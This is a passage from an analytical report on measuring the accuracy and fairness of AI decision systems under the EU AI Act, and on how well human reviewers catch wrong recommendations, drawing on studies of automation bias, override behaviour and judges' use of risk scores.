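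[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where r is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With r at 0.08 and n at 50, the interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The group may be doing slightly better than everyone else or nearly four times as badly. With 400 flags among 5,000 people, the observed rate would still be 8%, but the interval would shrink to between 7.3% and 8.8%.

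Another common method, bootstrapping, involves drawing many new test sets at random from the existing one and measuring how much the result varies. This measures sampling error well enough, but redrawing the same data can't add missing people or unrecorded outcomes.

### Fair to whom?

An overall accuracy figure can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 honest claimants are shift workers, and the system wrongly flags 150 of them, or 30%. It flags 340 of the other 9,300, or 3.7%. The total is still 490 wrongful flags, and accuracy is still 94.9%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the AI Act does require the provider's technical documentation to state accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, as well as overall accuracy.

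Once the figures are broken down by group, the provider has to decide which of them should be equal. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 claimants, with fraud five times as common in group A as in group B. In both groups, the system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 20 |
| Frauds caught | 90 | 18 |
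| Honest claimants flagged | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

An honest person runs the same risk in either group, but the lower base rate makes a flag much less reliable in group B.

If the developers equalise precision at 67% and still catch 18 frauds in group B, they can wrongly flag only nine honest people there, a false positive rate of 0.9%. An honest person in group A is then more than five times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

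Could they have both? At a 5% false positive rate, group B has 49 wrongful flags, and 67% precision would require 98 correct ones, but the group contains only 20 frauds. The developers could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 0.9%. To keep its precision at 67%, the system would then have to catch only about 17 of the group's 100 frauds, while still catching 18 of 20 in group B. Rearranging the precision formula from the 10,000-claims example gives the general relation

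false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If base rates differ between groups, a system can have equal precision and equal false positive rates across them only if its recall is very unequal or it produces no false positives. More training data won't remove this conflict unless it makes the system nearly perfect.

For accusations of fraud, equal false positive rates seem the better aim, since honest claimants bear the harm and cannot control how common fraud is among people like them. There is still a case for equal precision where officials rely heavily on what a flag means. Schnurr cautions against enforcing any single fairness metric, because doing so may inadvertently promote other biases. The base rates may also be skewed. If the agency has investigated group A more often than group B, some of the extra fraud recorded in group A may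 only reflect that difference in scrutiny.

### Better than the officials?

Even complete and honest measurements don't determine what result is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the minimum acceptable result the "acceptance threshold". "Pass mark" is a clearer term, because "threshold" can also mean the score at which a system flags a claim.

The most natural minimum standard is the accuracy of whoever does the job now. Schnurr proposes using average human accuracy, or that of a conventional technical system if one is commonly used and is more accurate than people. Schnurr would also include established AI systems in the comparison, but would not let one exceptional new product immediately make all its rivals unlawful. A provider that falls short could still go ahead by proving that the benefits to society outweigh the risks. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank,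 in a project that had support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft. CERRE states that these members are not responsible for the paper's contents.

The proposal is appealing because refusing a system for its mistakes is hard to defend if the officials it would replace make more of them. Applying the standard "at least as accurate as a human" requires someone to first decide how much a missed fraud matters relative to a wrongful accusation. Suppose the officials perform exactly like the cautious version, catching 120 frauds and wrongly accusing 98 people. The original system catches 60 more frauds but accuses 392 more honest claimants, so it has higher recall and lower precision than the officials.

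Often nobody has measured how accurate the officials are. If a test treats their past decisions as correct, every disagreement counts as the system's error, even when the official was wrong, so the system can never score higher than the officials. For a fair comparison, independent experts need to recheck a random sample of cases without knowing whether the official or the system decided them.

A fault in shared software can recur in every office and harm the same kind of claimant each time, whereas a harsh official harms only the people in one caseload. This is a reason to require a system that replaces officials to be more accurate than the average official. A lower standard may be enough for a system that only ranks files by urgency, provided somebody still opens every file. If a system does something no official did before, such as scanning every claimant's bank records, there is no human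 process to compare it with, so the agency has to justify the harm directly.

### A number in the law

A fixed limit would be easy to check, but it is hard to find one that means the same thing everywhere. If the law required 95% accuracy, the original benefit system would fail by a tenth of a percentage point, and software that flags nobody would pass. If it required 50% precision, the original system would pass in an agency where 10% of claims are fraudulent and fail in one where 2% are. If it capped the false positive rate at 5%, the system would pass in both agencies, although nearly three quarters of its flags in the agency with less fraud are wrong.

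Schnurr concludes that precise limits can rarely work across everything the Act covers, because strict limits would block useful systems and lenient ones would leave people unprotected. He prefers standards for particular fields. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues go further and argue that uniform thresholds "cannot work".

A weakness of case-by-case justification is that the provider writes it. A provider can run the test first and then pick the metric, the β and the human comparison that make the result look best. Documentation duties don't prevent this, because a justification written afterwards can still be coherent. It would help to require the cost ratio, the groups and the pass mark in writing before anyone runs the test. The pass mark should also include a rule for treating uncertainty. If no group may have a false positive rate above 10%, the small group with an observed rate of 8%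 passes on that figure but fails if the top of its interval, 19%, must also be within the limit. The stricter rule gives providers a reason to collect more data on small groups.

Fixed limits make most sense for a narrow use, such as one benefit where the agency knows the base rate and what each flag leads to. Elsewhere, the law could standardise the reporting and leave the limit open. Anyone who has the four counts for each group (correct and incorrect flags, correct and incorrect non-flags) can calculate the metric they prefer. But the cost ratio, meaning how many wrongful accusations are acceptable for each fraud caught, is a political question, and the vendor should not set it in a public benefit system.

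### The unfinished European standard

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for AI standards in 2023. In a 2025 decision, it renewed the request after significant delays and set a deadline of 31 August that year. The Commission wanted the accuracy standard to require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics in light of the risks to people. It also allowed specific metrics and levels for certain kinds of system "where justified".

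In January 2026 the plan was still to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. By July, Part 2 dealt with transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on standards work from Luxembourg, listed no accuracy part among the major standards in development. Accuracy is now Part 4, or prEN 18229-4. Its entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a project start date of 4 August 2026 and shows no draft text. Work on human oversight is well ahead. The draft of Part 3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October.

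StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". That makes a numerical limit for benefit flags or credit scores unlikely. Even before the split, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected a largely procedural standard that would leave the difficult choices to providers and eventually to the authorities that enforce the Act. More specialised help is uneven. The Luxembourg list includes a European draft on evaluating computer vision, which may help with face recognition. The closest match for a fraud or credit score is an international project on measuring classification and similar tasks.

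To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed delayed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, with any comments left for the next version. If Part 4 takes that route, an objection that the draft ignores missing outcomes may not be addressed until the second edition.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and the accuracy duty for listed uses begins on 2 December 2027. Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that follow one listed in the EU's Official Journal are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without a listed standard, each provider will have to persuade the authorities that its own metrics, test data and pass mark were appropriate.

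## How reviewers detect a wrong decision, and why they miss it

An organisation can count its reviewers' errors much as it counts a system's. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose doing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal, such as a faint sound, from background noise. In a review, the signal is a wrong recommendation.

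Two rates describe how a reviewer performs. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the wrongful override rate, F, is the share of correct ones that they override. H means little on its own, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation has a hit rate of 100%.

The theory assumes that every file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more of it on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides when suspicion passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of file apart:

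d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of zero overrides correct and wrong recommendations equally often. Response bias is the reviewer's general readiness to override, and a common measure of it is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the reviewer needs strong suspicion before acting. Separating the two measures is useful because a reviewer who can't see the errors needs better information, while one who sees them but lets them through may only need different instructions.

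Langer and colleagues extend the model to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. An official reviewing the refusal of one shift worker's application has nothing definite to detect until the agency decides which differences between groups it will accept.

### Thirty errors fixed and 38 added

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and overrides 4% of the correct recommendations. She fixes 30 errors but wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, so her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 58.

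The reviewer distinguishes wrong recommendations from correct ones reasonably well (d′ = 2.0), and she is 15 times as likely to override a wrong one as a correct one. But because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, she still overrides more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

To get the general condition, let e be the system's error rate and assume that both kinds of error are equally costly. Out of N recommendations, the reviewer fixes N × e × H and breaks N × (1 − e) × F. Review reduces errors only if the first number is larger, which means

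H ÷ F > (1 − e) ÷ e

| System's error rate | H ÷ F must exceed | Errors per 1,000 before review | After review by someone with H = 60%, F = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 112 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 76 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 58 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | about 44 |

A more accurate system is therefore harder to improve by review. This reviewer helps only if the system's error rate is above F ÷ (H + F), or 6.25%. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and the last two rows show that even a fairly discerning reviewer can make them worse.

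Measured rates can be much less favourable than hers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the deliberately planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Overriding the system whenever they disagreed would have reduced errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

In a *JAMA* viewpoint from August 2026, reported by Medical Economics, the technology investor Vinod Khosla and three co-authors come close to saying that accurate systems should run without reviewers in some kinds of medical care. They argue that where AI alone consistently beats people alone, having people correct it is likely to make the results worse.

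In the model, a reviewer with the same sensitivity can partly solve this problem by becoming more reluctant to override. With a d′ of 2.0 and a 5% error rate, the best cut-off for overriding catches only 32% of errors but overrides just 0.7% of correct recommendations. Per 1,000 files, she corrects 16 errors and introduces about six, so errors fall from 50 to about 40. At a 1% error rate, the best cut-off only lowers errors from 10 to about 9.5 per 1,000 files, a reduction that would hardly justify the expense of having someone read them all.

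Whether review reduces errors also depends on which files the reviewer sees. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, 490 of the 670 flags were wrong. For those flags, H ÷ F only has to exceed 0.37, and a reviewer with an H of 60% and an F of 4% would clear 294 honest claimants while letting about seven frauds go. Among the 9,330 unflagged claims, only 20 outputs were wrong, so the ratio would have to exceed 465, and this reviewer's is 15. The agency should have people review its flags, but would probably do harm by having them review the unflagged claims in the same way.

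### If one error is worse than the other

The condition changes if the errors differ in harm. Let C_O be the cost of a wrongful override and C_M the cost of a missed error. Review then does more good than harm only if

H ÷ F > [(1 − e) ÷ e] × [C_O ÷ C_M]

If all 1,000 recommendations are to refuse a benefit, a missed error leaves an eligible family without money, while a wrongful override pays someone who doesn't qualify. If the agency considers the first five times as bad as the second, the required ratio falls from 19 to 3.8, which the reviewer easily exceeds. She still raises the number of errors from 50 to 58, but the total harm falls from 250 units to 138, counting each wrongful override as one unit.

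The result reverses if the relative harm of the two errors is reversed. If the recommendations are to approve loans, and wrongly refusing a sound borrower is five times as harmful as missing a bad loan, the ratio must exceed 95. The same review then raises the harm from 50 units to 210.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a single item. The reviewer should act when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong item as from a correct one, where

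β* = [P(correct) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR is the value of leaving a correct item alone, and C_FA is the loss from changing it. V_H is the value of catching an error, and C_M is the loss from missing one. An agency that applied this reasoning would give its staff different instructions for refusals and approvals. The instruction "Override if you think it's wrong" doesn't account for the error rate or the losses.

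### Why errors get past people

To detect a wrong decision, a reviewer needs evidence that something is wrong, and has to notice that evidence and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat these as preconditions for successful monitoring, and reviews of credit, housing and benefit decisions can fail at each one.

The evidence that a decision is wrong is often not in the file. If the warehouse worker's file contains another woman's wages, reading it more carefully won't help much, because the official and the system are relying on the same wrong information. Calling the employer would help. If such calls let the reviewer in the example catch 80% of errors and wrongly override only 1% of correct recommendations, errors would fall from 50 to about 20.

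Reviewers can lose attention over long periods of monitoring, even when the evidence of an error is available to them. A clerk who handles 200 recommendations a day meets about two errors a day if the system is wrong 1% of the time, and about one a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. But a low catch rate doesn't prove inattention. When errors are rare, the best cut-off for flagging them is very strict. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.0 who uses that cut-off catches only about one error in ten. An auditor needs both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) to distinguish a sensibly strict reviewer from an inattentive one.

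Gaube and colleagues note that managers can make the problem worse by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that reviewers gradually lose skill when software does most of the work. A loan officer who has not assessed an application from scratch for three years may no longer have much of an independent opinion to compare with the score.

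Automation bias affects how reviewers interpret what they do notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

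| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group of radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The AI tool was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and may not apply to a tool they have used for a year.

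Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act places the duty concerning awareness of automation bias on the provider, who doesn't control causes such as the reviewer's motivation and the deployer's organisation. They also doubt that the duty would be easy to enforce, since proving that a reviewer was biased requires knowing what the right decision was.

Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first figure or opinion people see pulls their judgement towards it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) notes that public-sector systems typically show their assessment first and ask the official to confirm or change it. RisCanvi, a Catalan system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, works this way, and officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it classifies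 as high risk go on to reoffend. The first figure covers every classification and the second only the high-risk ones, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that officials accept many high-risk labels that turn out to be wrong.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured how a recommendation shifts people's cut-off. Its 290 participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and their cut-off (c) was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Knowledge of the subject predicted better sensitivity but didn't protect people from the shift.

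If fraud investigators respond in the same way, a referral from the system would make them more willing to conclude that there is fraud, but no better at recognising it. However, the people without AI had used a very high cut-off, and overall accuracy was about the same in every group, so a lower cut-off is not necessarily worse. It is worse if the extra false accusations do more harm than the extra missed cases would.

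### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

These pressures matter most when a system that used to work starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026. In the study, 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

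The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer, a technique called cognitive forcing.

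In the first block, the participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI alone. They must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one error. Even if all 48 had caught it, H ÷ F would have been about five, below the nine needed to break even at a 10% error rate.

By the last block, accuracy had fallen to 58%, although anyone who rejected every recommendation would have scored 100%. The group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendations scored 52%, and the group that saw them first scored 65%. The former group's unassisted answers had not become less accurate over the four blocks, so on balance its members switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

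Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses had dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

The participants did resist somewhat, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the AI. There is some doubt about the causes, because every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed, and the last block changed both the AI's reliability and the pictures. Nearly half reported no professional experience, though neither experience nor self-rated skill affected the results. A real system would probably fail more slowly or erratically than this one.

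The task is also medical, so it is indirect evidence about loans or benefits. A heart sound is already normal or abnormal when the physician hears it, whereas nobody can observe today whether a borrower will default next year, which should make errors in credit scores harder to detect. But a benefit official can ask for payslips, while the participants had only a recording and a short description of the patient. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a credit officer or claims assessor approving outputs 50 times a day would do better than these physicians. Neely is probably right about officials who only read a score, but less likely to be right about those who can check a disputed fact.

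### Judging first, explanations and training

Cognitive forcing failed in this study, although earlier results had favoured it. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. Incorrect AI support impaired their judgements more when they saw it before judging for themselves. But all the support was incorrect, so the experiment couldn't show whether judging first also made people reject good advice.

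The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. The people in Spain read seven testimonies per case, most of which pointed clearly to one verdict, while the physicians had to classify sounds, which many of them found hard. Writing down an answer first may help only people who have good grounds for that answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the first person never sees the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. Using over 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, including one on predicting rearrest, the researchers calculated how this arrangement would have performed. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

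| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, so automation bias was not their main problem. The tie-breakers did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the independent arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. The arrangement seems to raise average accuracy but offer poor protection when a system has broken down, which is a serious drawback in a safeguard.

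Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch wrong advice. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of AI advice with explanations and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. In Benk and Miller's experiment, a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered the response criterion, c, by 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the recommendation alone, again without a significant change in sensitivity. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view.

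Reviewers might catch more wrong decisions if the explanation named a fact they could check. With an explanation such as "Declared earnings are £400 below taxed earnings", an official knows what to ask the employer about. A fluent paragraph on why the claim looks suspicious mostly gives the official reasons to agree.

A confidence score can help only if it is lower when the system is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that confidence scores and training have inconsistent benefits.

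Doubts about training have grown since. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests whether wrong advice from a language model harms the diagnoses of physicians who know about AI. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports that 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked on six cases, and half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three. That half still anchored on the advice, and the newsletter concludes that better education isn't the solution. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but the newsletter's conclusion goes too far, because without an untrained group the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without training.

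### Planted errors and selective review

An employer can test its reviewers by planting errors among their files and measuring how many they catch. Neely suggests that any executive who relies on human oversight should do this. In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

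The test should also include correct recommendations that look surprising. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. A clerk who knows that the employer counts only missed errors can score well by overriding half the recommendations.

Small tests give only rough estimates of a reviewer's hit rate. If a clerk catches 22 of 50 planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 58%. If she catches all 10 in a smaller test, z(H) becomes infinite and d′ has no usable value. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which makes her hit rate 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%. The agency must also ensure that no planted refusal reaches a real claimant.

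Planted errors can also reveal when reviewers notice a mistake but don't act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad output without changing their own ratings. They revised 21% of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A reviewer's authority and preferences affect whether they act on a mistake, and better detection alone won't ensure that they do.

Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases changes the number of errors most. Suppose the system can sort its 1,000 recommendations into 200 uncertain ones, which contain 40 of the 50 errors, and 800 more certain ones, which contain the other 10. If the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overrides 4% of correct recommendations reads only the 200, she fixes 24 errors and introduces about six. The total falls from 50 to about 32, whereas it rose to 58 when she reviewed all 1,000.

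How much human review this saves depends on how well the system identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed people to review 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed 29.6% reviewed to reach the same level.

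Under selective review, nobody checks the errors that the system makes with high confidence, which may well include files that contain someone else's wages. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the main US food benefit and compares checking only the cases that AI flags with a combination of those checks and ordinary review. Even when the AI caught every error it was capable of detecting, checking only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, while the combination brought 27. When the AI caught only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Keeping some ordinary review of unflagged files therefore seems worth the expense, particularly for an agency that doesn't know how many errors its system misses.

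## What reviewers do with the power to override

A reviewer who notices a wrong recommendation still has to change it, and reviewers also change correct ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively, and an ordinary office can undermine all of them.

- *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A loan officer lacks it if her manager restores the refusal every time she approves someone the system rejected.
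- *Epistemic access* is knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. A target of 200 files a day removes it, because nobody can call an employer in two minutes.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A clerk on her 180th file may know exactly how to check a flag, but be too tired to keep her mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce risks while giving other people's interests their due. A clerk who has to write a report on every override, and expects the blame if one goes wrong, may approve a refusal she believes is mistaken.

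Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, an employer that gives a clerk two minutes per file can't fairly blame her for the errors she misses. Green warns that oversight policies encourage such unfair blame by letting agencies and vendors shift accountability onto front-line staff.

Having to justify decisions can make reviewers more attentive, but it can also make them afraid to depart from the system's output. A badly designed job can lead them to override outputs just to feel needed.

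The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", since that varies with the job. A job description therefore can't show whether a reviewer meets them. Finding out requires looking at what happens when reviewers use their discretion.

### A test with bankers and recruiters

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment on how reviewers use the power to override. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how it worked in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

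In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a "loan" of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units. They could return any amount of it.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy in the lending task from 91.7% to 84.5%.

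That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

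The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the largest possible gap, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Following the AI in one pair out of ten and choosing at random in the other nine would give the same result.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the experiment, show what this cost them:

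| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: units repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: if they had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| HR staff: sums completed by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| HR staff: if they had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance, and AI didn't improve their choices. The models' results in the table are probably too favorable, because the models were trained on the same pool of applicants that the professionals were choosing from.

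### What happened to discrimination

On their own, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The bankers showed no bias by gender or nationality, so most of this bias seems to have come from the HR staff. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but German professionals still favoured German applicants even though the AI ignored nationality.

The generic AI made discrimination against Italians worse, especially among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they worked alone. The two publications differ on gender. The conference paper reports that the generic AI turned an overall bias against men into one against women, whereas the detailed analysis in the full report finds that the bias against men shrank overall and reversed only among male professionals.

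People who mostly ignored the AI still absorbed some of its bias. This is possible because a weak influence that always pushes in the same direction can shift the totals for a whole group, even if it changes few individual choices.

The professionals also did not seem to know what was influencing them. They rated the two kinds of AI as equally fair, despite the warning, and those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. In interviews with 13 of them, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

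The task was artificial and the stakes were small, since bankers earned €4.40 on average and nobody lost a home or a job. A more serious limitation is that the researchers deliberately gave the models and the professionals the same facts about each applicant. A real loan officer can ask about a gap in someone's income, but these professionals could add only their own way of weighing six characteristics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers won't reliably remove a bias from a system, even when warned about it, but it provides little evidence about whether they can correct a false record.

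### Too much trust or too little?

These professionals behaved quite differently from the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. Expertise may be part of the reason. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, but that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithms less, which made them less accurate. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

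How reviewers err may also depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and similar work, where a correct answer already exists, and the opposite, algorithm aversion, in forecasts of what people will do. Credit scores are forecasts, while a face match or a check for undeclared wages is closer to diagnosis. Lenders might therefore have more trouble with staff who ignore good scores, while police forces might have more trouble with officers who accept bad matches.

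Ignoring a good system leads to worse decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination improved on people alone when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Today's models outperform people at more tasks than the models in those experiments did, so adding a person probably now worsens the AI's results more often. People in Berger and colleagues' 2026 analysis also made poor use of AI advice, mostly keeping their first opinion even when the AI was right.

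### Selective adherence

Reviewers can also trust a system about some people and not others. Researchers call this selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. In experiments, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

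This can make review both helpful and discriminatory. Suppose a benefit system wrongly flags 5% of the 2,000 honest claimants in each of two groups, or 100 people per group. Officials then clear 60 of those people in group A and 40 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged by the system | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Cleared by officials | 60 | 40 |
| Still wrongly flagged | 40 (2%) | 60 (3%) |

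Review has halved wrongful flags and helped both groups. But an honest person in group B is now one and a half times as likely to be wrongly accused as one in group A, although the system treated them alike. An audit of the software would find nothing wrong, so the disparity would show up only in a comparison of final decisions.

In Kentucky's courts, the racial gap in detention seems to have grown after judges began using risk scores, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of a 2019 paper by the economist Alex Albright. One reason was that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Another was that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more.

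The Joint Research Centre experiment only partly supports the idea. The professionals favoured the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, but they did so just as much without AI, and using a fair AI didn't stop them.

### Who gets the blame

Judges' decisions on bail, the conditions for releasing someone from jail before trial, provide better evidence on motives because the stakes are real. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a policy change in Kentucky that the legal scholar Megan Stevenson had examined earlier. The state's judges could already see whether each defendant was predicted to be at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The way risk was calculated did not change.

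Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants who got the new recommendation and for high-risk defendants, who didn't. Decisions not to demand money rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups. The policy also required judges to consider the prediction, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise to the recommendation itself in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

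As a check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge needs little help from software to see that they are low-risk, but lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The recommendation added no information about the defendant, so Albright suggests that it changed the judge's incentives. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have read the recommendation as official guidance on how lenient to be.

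Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little. The judges may have become more cautious about their careers without assessing defendants any better.

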